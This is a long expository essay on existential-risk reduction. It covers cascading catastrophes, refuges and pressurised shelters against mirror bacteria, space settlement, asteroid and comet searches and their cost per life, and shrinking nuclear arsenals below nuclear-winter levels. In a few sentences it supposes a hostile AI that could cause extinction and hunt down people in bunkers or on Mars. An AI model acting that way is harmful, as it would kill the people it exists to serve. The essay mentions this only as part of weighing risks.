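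Beckstead considers two related arguments. The first is that modern civilization does more harm than good, such as through its effects on animals and the environment, so an interruption might be welcome. He thinks its effects are good on balance and its faults much easier to correct by other means. The second is that a catastrophe might set back industry more than wisdom, leaving humanity more mature when it reached the most dangerous technologies. He doubts this because people find it hard to prepare for a technology decades ahead, whereas the quality of the people and institutions in charge when it arrives matters whatever the technology turns out to be, and a catastrophe would probably lower that quality.

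### Cascading failures

This approach treats hazards one at a time, which some researchers think is the basic error. Cremer and Kemp criticize the field for "simplistic, threat-based models of risk assessment" and want it to learn from disaster risk reduction, where researchers study how exposed and vulnerable a society is as well as the hazards it faces. On this view, a world-ending disaster would probably involve a series of failures, each setting off the next. The first may be something nobody would have classed as an extinction risk, so on this view it is a mistake to study extinction separately from lesser catastrophes.

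Studying hazards one at a time can miss the existential risk they pose in combination. Suppose a great war and a great pandemic each have a 5% chance of happening this century, and humanity would recover from either alone but not from both together. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.25%. But if a war would wreck hospitals and laboratories and so raise the chance of a pandemic to 30%, the chance of war followed by pandemic is 1.5%, six times as high. The formula p2 + q × p1 can account for this sequence, but only if the q for war includes the pandemics that war makes more likely.

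Rodriguez met experts who share this concern. Several academics in a Princeton research group on global systemic risk, and Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilization, think that civilization would probably collapse if half the population died, or even fewer. They argue that industries depend on one another across borders and that efficiency has left little spare capacity. She is more optimistic, though she reports that one expert put the threshold for economic collapse at 40% of people dead or not working. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey raised a similar difficulty about AI. They thought it was becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others disagreed and considered the main non-AI dangers substantial risks in their own right.

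Someone in the level 2 school can accept that failures cascade but deny that they would reach everyone. The trade and travel that spread failures around the world would stop after a global collapse, and Rodriguez expects the remaining groups to be cut off from one another and to face different problems. So interdependence may raise p1 a great deal but p2 hardly at all. It would also raise q, because the survivors would be more likely to start from a very low level, with little fuel and few working institutions. A funder who takes cascades seriously has reason to pay for things that help whatever the initial disaster is, such as food that doesn't depend on long supply chains and power grids that engineers can restart without outside help.

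## Refuges on Earth and settlements in space

Rodriguez expects humanity to survive a collapse because there would be many scattered groups of survivors, and at least one would probably pull through. A refuge is meant to set up one such group in advance. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, uses the word for a place designed to make its occupants especially likely to survive a global catastrophe and able to help rebuild afterwards. Refuges are the clearest example of a proposed measure that reduces only existential risk, since they would protect almost none of the eight billion people now alive.

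### The proposals

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2008 that a disaster might leave a population just above or just below the smallest one that could keep humanity going, so a modest preparation could decide whether humanity survives. He thought that a refuge permanently housing as few as 100 people would significantly improve the odds. Because a hundred people can't run an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one, he suggested filling the refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers and the tools they find useful, rather than the machines and books we value today. Their descendants would have to repeat most of the development that led to industrial society.

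Jason Matheny, who later ran RAND, cited Hanson's figure in a 2007 paper and added that fewer than 100 people founded the original populations of the Americas and Polynesia. He accepted that a hundred people would need thousands of years to repopulate the Earth, but considered this a small setback compared with extinction. (Growing at 0.5% a year, they would reach eight billion in about 3,600 years.) Matheny knew of bunkers for government leaders and vaults for crop seeds, but of no remote, self-sufficient and permanently occupied refuge meant for humanity as a whole.

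In 2014, the philosopher Karim Jebari proposed a refuge based on an idea from safety engineering. Engineers can't foresee every way a ship might start to sink, so they divide the hull into watertight compartments. Jebari's equivalent is an isolated, self-sufficient underground refuge. It would always have people in it, because he was thinking mainly of disasters that nobody has predicted.

*Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) proposes the most demanding design, a refuge completely independent of the Earth's surface, built underground, underwater or in space. Secrecy would protect the occupants from desperate outsiders, and the refuge would have to be pleasant enough that people agreed to live there. Stored food takes up a lot of room. Growing plants freshens the air but may make the refuge depend on the surface. Making food chemically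 uses less energy but produces less appetizing meals. An underground refuge would also overheat unless it could release its waste heat, for example into groundwater or a glacier.

These proposals are hard to combine because they require different skills. A refuge would need people who can run the chemical food plant during the catastrophe and people who know how to live off the land after it. These are unlikely to be the same people, so a refuge with both probably needs well over a hundred occupants.

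### What has to be true for a refuge to matter

Beckstead treats a refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will happen, that the people in the refuge will survive it, and that they can then help civilization recover when the people outside couldn't have managed without them. If any of these turns out false, there was no special reason to build the refuge.

As an illustration with invented numbers, consider a refuge for 100 people that costs $1 billion over a century. There is a 2% chance in that time of a catastrophe of the kind it is designed for, and the occupants have a 50% chance of surviving it. If they do, there is a 1% chance that humanity would have been lost without them. The refuge would then lower existential risk by 2% × 50% × 1%, or one in ten thousand. It would also save at most one occupant on average (2% × 50% × 100), so as a way of saving people now alive it would cost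 at least $1 billion per life, far more than any health service would pay.

Counting future people gives a very different answer, even without a vast future. Under Thorstad's constant risk of 20% per century, humanity's expected future is five centuries. At ten billion lives a century, a one in ten thousand increase in the chance of having that future is worth five million lives, at a cost of $200 each (ignoring the millennia of rebuilding). If the 1% should have been 0.001%, the cost rises to $200,000 per life. So the case for refuges may depend less on the size of the far future than on whether the people inside would prevent extinction.

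Beckstead went through the hazards that earlier authors had proposed and asked, for each, whether they would.

| Kind of disaster | Examples | What a refuge could do |
|---|---|---|
| Too destructive | Hostile AI, alien invasion, runaway nanotechnology, some physics disasters | Nothing, because the occupants would die too |
| Too mild | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Nothing, because enough people would survive elsewhere |
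| Too long-lasting | Climate change, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts | Little, because the occupants would come out to the same damaged environment |
| Intense but temporary destruction | Engineered pandemics, cobalt bombs | Perhaps shelter the only survivors |
| Global food crisis | Asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear winter | Perhaps keep a store of food out of everyone else's reach |
| Social collapse | Extreme pandemics and wars | Perhaps keep one organized group together |

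Beckstead finds hardly any disaster that would plausibly leave only the people in a refuge alive, though much of the earlier writing assumes this. No one is publicly known to have built a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon with a cobalt casing meant to spread radioactive fallout that lasts for years, and its fallout would probably be too uneven to kill everyone. An engineered pandemic is a more plausible candidate, but someone would have to make a special effort to infect the most isolated people on Earth.

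In a food crisis, a refuge couldn't add much to the world's grain stocks, livestock and fish. It might still help if there were enough food for some people, but fighting or pressure to share equally stopped anyone from getting enough. A hidden refuge would avoid that fight, but a small armed group that seized and held a grain elevator might too. After a social collapse, a refuge would have a tiny share of the surviving food, tools and skills, but it might be the only place with all three and a group of people who had agreed to work together. Beckstead thinks isolation and coordination are the most promising uses of a refuge and that both deserve more analysis.

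He isn't persuaded by Jebari's appeal to the unforeseen. If a refuge would decide the outcome in almost none of the disasters we can think of, he sees little reason to expect better of those we can't. (He looks only at single catastrophes. In a cascade, such as a war followed by a pandemic, the second blow might fall when the other survivors were already few and hungry, and a refuge could matter more.)

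The row for disasters that are too destructive for a refuge to help is important because it includes AI. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, while their medians for biological, nuclear and natural causes add up to about 0.09%. On their figures, a flawless refuge that was ready on the first day could therefore reduce extinction risk by at most about 0.09 percentage points, though it might also help recovery after disasters that people outside it survived. The benefit could be far larger on Ord's estimate of 3.3% for engineered pandemics.

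### The refuges that exist already

Some places where people already live or work are partial refuges by accident. Switzerland has 300,000 communal bunkers, with room for its whole population and a million more people, but only enough food for four and a half months. At least nine governments have bunkers from which officials could keep governing. Radius Engineering, a private builder, estimates that 10,000 people on three continents have access to its shelters. An American nuclear submarine has a crew of more than 100 and can stay underwater for more than 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples know how to live without modern technology and rarely meet anyone who might infect them.

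None of these refuges is ideal. The American government built its bunker at Mount Weather for men only, and the US Navy was just beginning to assign women to attack submarines when Beckstead wrote. An all-male group could not repopulate the world. Isolated hunter-gatherers would very likely survive, but they might never rebuild an industrial civilization. If Mokyr is right that modern science grew out of one unusual culture, that would be a reason to include people familiar with that culture in a refuge. Even so, a new refuge is useful only in a disaster that none of the existing ones covers, which is a much narrower category than disasters that kill most people.

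Beckstead conjectures, without laying out a detailed case, that other measures would do more to prevent a catastrophe from which we never recover. He lists ordinary biosecurity and nuclear security, tests of ways to scale up food production quickly in a crisis, and more of the skills, equipment and food that any survivors would need. The first two would also save people in catastrophes that humanity would survive. On this view, someone who cares only about existential risk should still mostly fund broad measures.

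### A threat that suits a shelter

Beckstead acknowledged that an engineered disease might travel through animals or the environment and so reach even people who have no contact with outsiders. At the end of 2024, a group of scientists warned of a similar threat from mirror bacteria, which would be made of mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Nobody has built them yet, but immune systems and natural predators might fail to stop them. If they spread through soil, dust and air, most of the accidental refuges would stop working, because uncontacted peoples would breathe in the bacteria and submarines would eventually have to surface.

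Ulrik Horn had been designing large general-purpose refuges before he proposed a much smaller shelter in *Last Line of Defense* (Horn 2024). It is a plastic tent that a fan keeps inflated with filtered air. The pressure inside is slightly higher than outside, so air flows out through any small hole and carries particles away with it. The tent has to stand inside a barn, garage or warehouse, because a strong gust could briefly overcome the pressure inside and push unfiltered air in.

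The main question is how clean the air must be. Horn takes four people and allows each 40 cubic metres of fresh air a day, about twice what a person needs. That comes to 160 cubic metres a day and nearly 60,000 a year, which he rounds up to 10^5. For the outdoor air he uses 10^7 microbes per cubic metre, roughly the highest count that anyone has recorded in a dust storm. The filters would then face 10^12 microbes over the year. He assumes that a single one getting through would multiply and kill everybody inside, and he wants the chance of that to be no more than 1%. The filters may therefore let through only one microbe in 10^14:

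10^5 m³ × 10^7 microbes per m³ × 10^−14 = 0.01 microbes a year.

A standard high-efficiency filter lets through about one particle in 2,000. If each filter in a row did equally well, four would let through one in 1.6 × 10^13 and five would easily meet the target. The best evidence that rows of filters work comes from the Los Alamos laboratory, which tested them for plants that produced plutonium dust. They cut the dust 10^12-fold on average and 10^10-fold at worst. Horn is fairly certain that the method can be extended to 10^14. But with the measured performance, his own figures give one microbe a year on average and a hundred at worst, so the step he has yet to demonstrate is the one that keeps the occupants alive. (He also assumes a year-long dust storm made up entirely of mirror bacteria, and a lower count outdoors would ease the problem in proportion.)

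The materials are cheap. Horn prices a version for six people at $46,400, or about $7,700 each:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solar power, batteries and backup | $12,000 |
| Inflatable tent | $10,300 |
| Food for six for a year | $7,200 |
| Hydrogen peroxide generator for disinfection | $5,000 |
| Water sterilization | $4,000 |
| Filters and ducts | $3,900 |
| Waste system | $2,000 |
| One protective suit | $2,000 |

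The cost would be $11,000 each for four occupants, the number used in the filter calculation. But Horn rounded the volume of air up to 10^5 cubic metres a year, which is more than even six people would breathe. With six occupants, the materials to keep Hanson's hundred people alive for a year would cost less than $800,000, which many individuals could afford. These costs leave out labour, the surrounding building and a well.

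Horn had first published the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where its title is now *A Mirror Bio Shelter Might Cost as Little as USD10,000*. He asked readers there to vote on possible objections. One was that his claim about cost-effectiveness was misleading. He changed the title in response and agreed that adding up the cost of materials doesn't show how much existential risk a shelter removes. Other objections were that only rich people could afford shelters, and that a foreign government might take them for preparations for biological warfare. The last objection matters even to someone who cares only about extinction, because a biological arms race could easily add more risk than a few hundred tents remove.

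### Surviving for how long?

Horn says he would count it as a success if 70% of the shelters worked in a crisis. A 30% failure rate might be fine for the species, although a 30% chance of death is terrible for a family choosing a shelter. If 25 shelters hold six people each and 70% of the shelters work, about 105 people survive, which is Hanson's number. As with Rodriguez's groups of survivors, this depends on the shelters failing independently, and they may all fail in the same month if every tent has the same faulty seal.

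The hardest problem, raised by a commenter called Florin, is how long a shelter can keep working. Florin thinks a few months is probably feasible. Over years, gaskets turn brittle, spare batteries fail and folded plastic weakens along its creases. Over decades, survival looks close to impossible unless most of industry moves indoors as well. If mirror bacteria never went away, they would fall into Beckstead's category of disasters that last too long for a refuge to help. Horn calls shelters a "desperate, last-minute effort", and expects them to help only if the bacteria become scarcer after some months or if people elsewhere find a remedy. Going outside early would be dangerous. The best suits Horn found let in about one particle in 50,000, so an hour outside in his scenario of a year-long dust storm would still expose the wearer to some 300 microbes.

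Testing has made limited progress, and none of the work described here tested people living in a sealed shelter for a year. Horn planned to build a first unit in early 2025. He also co-wrote a RAND report, *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), which judged physical defences plausible even against a germ that persists in the environment. The report recommends specific equipment in specific quantities for faster-spreading and stealthier diseases, but for the persistent germ it recommends building and testing prototypes and answering basic questions about how well shelters and suits perform. In *Sealing my House Against Pathogens*, the blogger chillphysicsenjoyer describes an attempt to seal and pressurize a British flat using insulation foam.

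### Shelters for everyone

The same threat has prompted plans to protect whole populations. *The Four Pillars*, an essay on biodefence, says Finland and Switzerland have shelters for all their citizens, but these would cover only about 0.2% of humanity. It proposes a guidebook that would let ordinary people turn a building into a shelter within two weeks, using materials to hand, and cut the germs in its air by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Developing the guidebook might cost $5–10 million a year. According to 80,000 Hours, Andrew Snyder-Beattie's team at Open Philanthropy thinks the wider plan, which also covers protective equipment, early detection and medicines, could at least halve the risk of extinction from biological catastrophes.

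A factor of a hundred thousand is far below 10^14. In Horn's dust storm, a four-person shelter with that factor would let in ten million microbes a year. Household shelters can therefore work only if the outdoor air is far cleaner than he assumes, or if infecting someone takes many microbes.

Pressurizing an ordinary house is also hard. *Surviving Mirror Life*, a manual by someone who has tested thousands of buildings for leaks, suggests keeping indoor pressure about 25 pascals above the pressure outside. An average older house in the north-eastern United States leaks 4,000 cubic feet of air a minute in a standard test at 50 pascals. As a rule of thumb, leakage rises with the 0.65 power of pressure, so the same house would leak about 2,500 cubic feet a minute at 25 pascals. Careful sealing removes a quarter to a third of that, leaving 1,700 to 1,900. The fan of a household furnace or air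 conditioner moves between 800 and 2,000 cubic feet a minute, and less when pushing air through a dense filter. Many families would therefore have to seal off a few rooms and pressurize only those.

If the method worked, though, it would save millions of people, and it would also help in milder outbreaks. It would be a broad measure that uses the same physics as Horn's tent. Governments may prefer this direction for their own reasons. For example, in its call for proposals *Shelters of the Future*, Sweden's innovation agency Vinnova seeks new types of shelter to add to the country's 64,000 because of the worsening security situation.

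### Whole countries as refuges

GCRI's *Pandemic Refuges* summarizes a study by Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams of China and Western Australia, which both kept the spread of COVID-19 very low for the first two years of the pandemic without putting people in bunkers. Neither is an island nation, the type of refuge earlier researchers had favoured. China has long, populated land borders, and Western Australia is connected to the rest of its country by desert. Although China is authoritarian and Western Australia is democratic, both had centralized government, the ability to isolate themselves and a strong wish to keep the virus out.

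These refuges protected over a billion people, most of whom lived fairly normal lives, so they did not reduce existential risk alone. They would also have done well on a condition that most bunkers don't meet. If the pandemic had destroyed the rest of the world, the survivors would have included engineers, farmers and scientists, with working factories and universities, which a hundred people underground could not match.

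The evidence from COVID-19 is limited because the pandemic did not meet most published definitions of a global catastrophe. Also, while the study was under review, China was struggling to contain the Omicron variant and Western Australia decided to open its borders. A deadlier disease would give governments more reason to keep their borders closed, but a more contagious one would be harder to keep out. Governments also need warning to close a border in time. A disease that spread for months before anyone fell ill would already be inside the country, and wind could carry mirror bacteria across a closed border. These are the cases in which a permanently occupied, sealed refuge would still add protection.

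### Settling space

A settlement on Mars would serve the same purpose as a refuge on Earth, but at a greater distance. It would escape an asteroid impact, a supervolcano, a nuclear winter and, with careful quarantine, a pandemic. It might also escape runaway nanotechnology or a physics disaster that consumed the Earth, which no refuge here could survive. It might not escape a hostile AI, because an AI able to hunt down people in bunkers could probably also build a rocket to reach Mars.

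A refuge on Earth would protect people from most of these hazards more easily than a settlement in space would. After a ten-kilometre asteroid hit, the Earth would still have breathable air, liquid water and the gravity our bodies are used to. Mirror bacteria might make the outdoors permanently deadly, but people on Mars would also have to live in sealed rooms, and they would have to make their air as well as filter it.

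That difference affects how many people a settlement needs. Hanson's hundred could fall back on hunting and gathering, but settlers on Mars would need an industrial society just to keep breathing. In 2020 the engineer Jean-Marc Salotti compared the hours of work that survival requires with the hours a group can supply, and estimated that 110 people might be enough. Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, has usually said a million. Their numbers differ because they disagree about how much of modern industry the settlers would have to reproduce. Until the settlers can make every essential part themselves, they would eventually die if civilization on Earth ended.

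The International Space Station cost more than $100 billion, usually houses about seven people, and depends on regular deliveries. Matheny thought refuges on Earth would probably be more cost-effective than refuges in space. Baum and colleagues agree that space refuges can be very expensive, but suggest adding them to missions that governments and companies would fly anyway for science, politics or profit, so that only the extra cost counts. However, the expensive part is making a base able to manage without the Earth, which none of those purposes requires.

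The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space would make extinction more likely. Technology that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Independent settlements might become rivals of the Earth, with few shared interests and terrible weapons, and fear of war with them could lead governments to impose oppressive control. Supporters of settlement reply that a war between planets would be less likely to kill everyone than a war on a single one. On the superforecasters' figures, settlement could remove at most 0.09 percentage points of extinction risk this century, so a 0.1% chance of it causing extinction would outweigh the benefit. The timing also supports Deudney's argument, since people would be able to move asteroids long before any settlement could survive alone.

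Nobody lives beyond Earth orbit yet, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. In February 2026, Musk said SpaceX had shifted its focus from Mars to building a city on the Moon, which he thought might take less than ten years, compared with more than twenty for Mars. The Moon is easier to supply because it is only a few days away. But it has little of the carbon and nitrogen needed to grow food, so a city there might depend on Earth for longer than one on Mars.

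## The asteroid search that began with the largest objects

A refuge might shelter a few people after an asteroid impact, but people might also be able to prevent the impact. Asteroids follow predictable orbits, so once astronomers have tracked one for long enough, they can usually tell whether it will hit the Earth in the next hundred years. A few decades' warning would leave time to push it off course. Since 1998, NASA has supported a search for near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to ours. The search began with the largest, as a programme that put extinction ahead of smaller disasters would, but that order also suited people who cared only about the next few decades.

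### Size, frequency and damage

Small asteroids are far more common than large ones. In *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization*, Stokes, Barbee and colleagues (2017) estimated that about 25,000 near-Earth objects are wider than 140 metres but only about 934 are wider than a kilometre. They also simulated nearly 60 million impacts, varying the place, speed, angle and density, to find the average number of deaths at each size. In the table below, the interval for the largest size comes from Newberry's *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (2021), and the interval for the smallest assumes that a small object is as likely to hit the Earth as a large one.

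| Diameter | Average time between impacts of at least this size | Average deaths from one impact of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 140 m | about 20,000 years | 44,000 |
| 1 km | about 500,000 years | 111 million |
| 10 km | about 150 million years | more than 4.6 billion |

An asteroid 140 metres across causes damage mainly through its blast. Most asteroids of this size would come down over sea or empty land and kill hardly anyone, but in rare cases one would destroy a city. An asteroid around a kilometre across can throw up enough debris to disrupt the climate worldwide. In simulations, half of the impacts at this size had global effects, as did all of those above 1.6 kilometres. The asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs was about ten kilometres across.

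Nobody has observed a large impact, so estimates of the higher death tolls depend on judgement. In NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003), a team of scientists assumed that a 1.6-kilometre asteroid would kill a tenth of humanity. They added ten percentage points for each doubling of the asteroid's mass, which gives 90% at ten kilometres. The 2017 team built on the same scale. Whether anyone would survive the largest impacts is a separate question. Newberry points out that people live in many different environments and have useful technology, and assumes only that a ten-kilometre impact has at least a 1% chance of causing extinction.

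### The two goals

NASA joined an international effort called Spaceguard in 1998. SpaceDaily's *NASA Releases Near-Earth Object Search Report* (2003) describes its goal as finding and tracking over 90% of the near-Earth objects wider than a kilometre by the end of 2008. By 2003, astronomers had found about 60% of them, according to Universe Today, and NASA asked a team of scientists whether to search for smaller ones. The team recommended finding 90% of the potentially hazardous objects wider than 140 metres, and expected this to cost between $236 million and $397 million. In 2005, Congress ordered NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects wider than 140 metres by 2020.

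The first goal is complete. Newberry reports that astronomers have found over 95% of the asteroids wider than a kilometre, very probably including every one wider than ten kilometres. The second goal is far behind schedule. The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* reports that astronomers have found 43% of the asteroids that goal covers, and would need another 30 years to finish at the current rate.

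NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to speed this up. It will detect asteroids by their heat, so it can find those that reflect little sunlight, and it will observe parts of the sky that the Sun's glare hides from telescopes on the ground. NASA plans to launch it no earlier than September 2027, and the Planetary Society gives June 2028 as the latest date. NASA (2026) reported in October that the sunshade, the spacecraft's largest component, was close to its final form. According to UCLA's *Mission Requirements*, the aim is to find two-thirds of the hazardous asteroids above 140 metres within five years, and more than 90% within 10 to 12. On that schedule, NASA would reach 90% between 2037 and 2040, almost two decades late.

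### Expected losses before and after the first search

The 2003 team multiplied the frequency of impacts at each size by the damage they would do to get an average yearly loss. Almost every asteroid found turns out to be harmless for the next century, and people would have a chance to deflect any that wasn't, so the team counted only undiscovered objects as a remaining risk. The table below adds up its central estimates by size, first as if nobody had found any asteroids and then as the team projected for 2008.

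| Diameter | People affected per year, before any search | People affected per year, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 140 m | 40 | 40 |
| 140–900 m | 176 | 158 |
| 900 m–9 km | 1,016 | 96 |
| Over 9 km | 22 | 0 |
| All sizes | 1,254 | 295 |

Objects between 900 metres and nine kilometres accounted for four-fifths of the original loss and nearly all of the reduction. More than half of the deaths from global effects came from asteroids between 1.4 and 2.8 kilometres, which are big enough to cause a worldwide disaster but much more common than larger ones. Objects the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs accounted for under 2% of the total because they are so rare, even though a single one could kill nearly everybody.

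These figures are rough. The team's estimates of deaths from global effects before any search ranged from 322 to 3,065 a year. The 140–900 metre row is also too high. Most of the people counted there are those whose homes a tsunami would flood, and the team expected about nine in ten of them to escape. The team's formula also implied nearly four times as many objects above 140 metres as the 2017 team estimated.

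Stokes and colleagues put the original loss higher, at about 2,500 deaths a year, with only three of those from tsunamis. They expected about 180 deaths a year to remain by 2023, 95% of them from global effects. Their simulations included some unusually fast and dense asteroids, so even objects 600 metres across could sometimes harm the whole world. By their figures, the few large asteroids not yet found are a greater danger to people now alive than the thousands of small ones.

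### Why the two aims agreed at first

Starting with the largest objects was easier because they reflect more light. A one-kilometre asteroid reflects about 50 times as much as an equally dark one 140 metres across, and a telescope that can find one-kilometre asteroids will find ten-kilometre ones more easily still. By 2003, the catalogue was close to complete for objects wider than about two to three and a half kilometres. Someone concerned only with impacts that could kill everyone outright could have stopped the search then.

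Focusing on the largest objects to reduce existential risk would have required extreme confidence that humanity would recover from smaller impacts. Before the search, the chance per century of an impact was 1 in 1.5 million for objects over ten kilometres and 1 in 5,000 for objects between one and ten. If 1% of the larger impacts cause extinction, p2 is 1 in 150 million, and p1 is 1 in 5,000. The break-even q is therefore about 1 in 30,000, and if humanity would fail to recover from a larger share of the smaller impacts than that, they contributed more existential risk than the larger ones. Even if every ten-kilometre impact killed everyone, the break-even q would be only 1 in 300. So people who wanted to protect the distant future and people who wanted to save lives this century both had good reason to choose the one-kilometre goal.

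Once astronomers had found the large asteroids, the case for searching further rested more on preventing catastrophes in general than on preventing extinction. The chance of a ten-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth in the next century is now about 1 in 150 million, and finding a 140-metre asteroid may save a city but does almost nothing to prevent extinction. Someone who cares only about extinction therefore has little reason to pay for a search for 140-metre asteroids, which the 2017 team expected to cost between $750 million and $2 billion. That search will, however, also find most of the larger asteroids still missing. Newberry puts the remaining chance of an impact by an asteroid between one and ten kilometres at 1 in 120,000 per century, and a small share of those impacts might lead to a collapse without recovery.

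### Matheny's estimate

The best-known case for asteroid defence as a way to prevent extinction is a short calculation by Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*. He imagined a system to detect and deflect asteroids that costs $20 billion over a century and halves the chance of an extinction-level impact, which he took to be one in a million per century. If humanity would otherwise last 1.6 million years with a population of ten billion, an extinction would destroy 1.6 × 10^16 years of life. The cost per year of life saved is then

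$20 billion ÷ (10^−6 × 0.5 × 1.6 × 10^16) = $2.50.

The assumed cost is plausible. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* uses a figure of $250 million a year, which would total $25 billion over a century. The figure comes from a 2010 report that covered the search for 140-metre asteroids and a deflection test.

Nearly all of the benefit goes to future generations. If one counts only the ten billion people alive at the time and gives each another 40 years, the cost rises 40,000-fold, to $100,000 per year of life. By Newberry's account, government programmes commonly value a year of life at more than that, so the system might still be worth buying, but it would no longer be an extraordinary bargain. (People also dispute whether a government may justify public spending by benefits to generations so far off.)

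The first search has also weakened the case. If the chance of an extinction-sized impact is 1 in 150 million instead of 1 in a million, Matheny's $2.50 rises to $375. If it is also true that only 1% of such impacts would end humanity, the figure rises to $37,500, even with all 1.6 million years counted.

Matheny thought asteroid defence was justified even without counting future generations. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes him as saying that ordinary valuations of life would warrant spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year even if humanity were going to die out within a generation. That fits the later estimates of expected deaths. At $9 million per life, the American figure that Newberry uses, preventing 2,500 deaths a year would be worth about $22 billion. Most of that comes from survivable impacts, which Matheny's $2.50 figure leaves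 out. But the $22 billion is the value of removing the whole risk as it stood before anyone had searched for asteroids. Stokes and colleagues valued the loss remaining in 2023 at about $757 million a year. Boslough (2019) doubts that anyone can objectively price irreplaceable losses such as lives and ancient cities.

Newberry repeated the exercise for the search that astronomers actually carried out, which cost about $600 million. He assumed that an impact by an object between one and ten kilometres across would kill 1.9 billion people, and that early detection would give a 1 in 20 chance of preventing this. The search then cost about $31,600 per life saved, without counting future generations. For ten-kilometre objects alone, he assumed a 1% chance of extinction and 10^14 future lives on Earth, and got $18,000 per life, so the two justifications were about equally strong. If humanity might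 spread through the Solar System, each dollar would save around 500 million lives. If we count only people now alive, and assume that a ten-kilometre impact would kill all of them, the cost is $2.4 million per life.

He also estimates that spending $1.2 billion to remove the remaining extinction risk from asteroids would save lives for under $1,800 each. But this estimate leaves out two factors that he applied to the past search: the 1% chance that a ten-kilometre impact causes extinction, and the 1 in 20 chance that detection prevents the harm. Including both raises the cost to $3.6 million per life, even with 10^14 future lives at stake. Spending the same money on asteroids between one and ten kilometres across would save lives for about $1.5 million each, again including the 1 in 20 chance. So at this point, work on survivable impacts saves more lives per dollar, even without counting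 the chance that humanity fails to recover from them.

### Long-period comets

Long-period comets take more than 200 years to go around the Sun. Most of those that will pass near the Earth this century are still too far away to see with any telescope, so astronomers can't catalogue them as they do asteroids. But only two came within 15 million kilometres of the Earth between 1900 and the middle of 2016, compared with 649 approaches by asteroids wider than about 900 metres. Both official teams put the threat from comets at about 1% of the total.

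Comets matter more for extinction risk than for the risk of smaller catastrophes, because the number of large asteroids falls faster with size than the number of large comets does. The 2003 team thought it possible, "perhaps even likely", that long-period comets have caused most of the extinction-level impacts in the Earth's history. Its figures imply a chance of about 1 in 45 million per century that a comet wider than nine kilometres will hit the Earth, roughly three times the remaining chance for asteroids of that size.

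Detection might not help much. Astronomers rarely discover these comets beyond the orbit of Jupiter, and the journey from there to the Earth takes about nine months. Escaping gas also pushes a comet slightly off course, which makes its path hard to predict. Stokes and colleagues describe a simulation of two real comets with their orbits altered to hit the Earth. For Hyakutake, the calculated chance of impact reached 5% only 50 days beforehand and 50% only in the last 20 days. For the larger Hale-Bopp, it reached 5% a year ahead but 50% only in the last three months. Even large telescopes stationed near Jupiter's orbit might not add much warning.

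Both teams therefore advised NASA to spend its money on asteroids. NEO Surveyor will also look for comets, and UCLA lists finding as many as possible among the mission's goals. But no space agency seems to run a search or a defence specifically for long-period comets. A defence would probably need rockets kept ready at all times, and these would bring the danger Deudney describes, because they could also push an object towards the Earth.

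Even someone who cares only about extinction could accept this neglect. If 1% of impacts by the largest comets would end humanity, the risk of extinction from them is about 1 in 4.5 billion per century. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from biological causes by 2100 was about half a million times as high. People who want some protection against comets could store food or develop ways to produce it with little sunlight, which would also help after a supervolcano or a nuclear war.

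## Nuclear arsenals too small to cause a nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is the cold, dark period that would follow if smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war blocked sunlight for years. It could starve people thousands of kilometres away, and it is the main reason to think that a nuclear war could endanger everyone, not only the countries fighting it. *Winter-Safe Deterrence* (Baum, 2015) proposed shrinking the world's arsenals until they could no longer cause a nuclear winter, and letting governments make up for the reduction with other weapons. The plan is meant to keep the worst wars from ruining humanity's long-term future, though it would not make wars any rarer.

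### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion over a city ignites flammable things kilometres away, and the blast wrecks buildings and starts more fires. If enough fuel lies close together, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a single huge blaze whose powerful column of hot air carries soot upward. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. But if soot reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, sunlight warms the dark particles, which makes them rise further, and they spread around the world and stay up for years. The ground then gets less light and becomes colder and drier. The stratosphere also loses ozone, which lets more ultraviolet light through.

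Baum cites estimates that five million tonnes of soot from a war between India and Pakistan would cool the world by about 1.25°C within a year. A war between the United States and Russia might produce 150 million tonnes and cool it by about 8°C. Farming is sensitive to much smaller changes, because one badly timed frost can destroy a year's crop. After Mount Tambora erupted in 1815, the world cooled by only about half a degree, yet food ran short and people called 1816 the year without a summer.

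*Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) summarizes the best-known research on what this would do to food supplies. In that research, Robock, Xia and their colleagues linked a climate model to models of crops, fisheries and livestock. The results below use the 2010 population of about 6.7 billion. They assume that international food trade stops, that people eat half of the grain now fed to animals, and that each country gives as many people as possible just enough food to survive and the rest nothing.

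| Weapons used on cities | Size of each (kilotons) | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 | 15 | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

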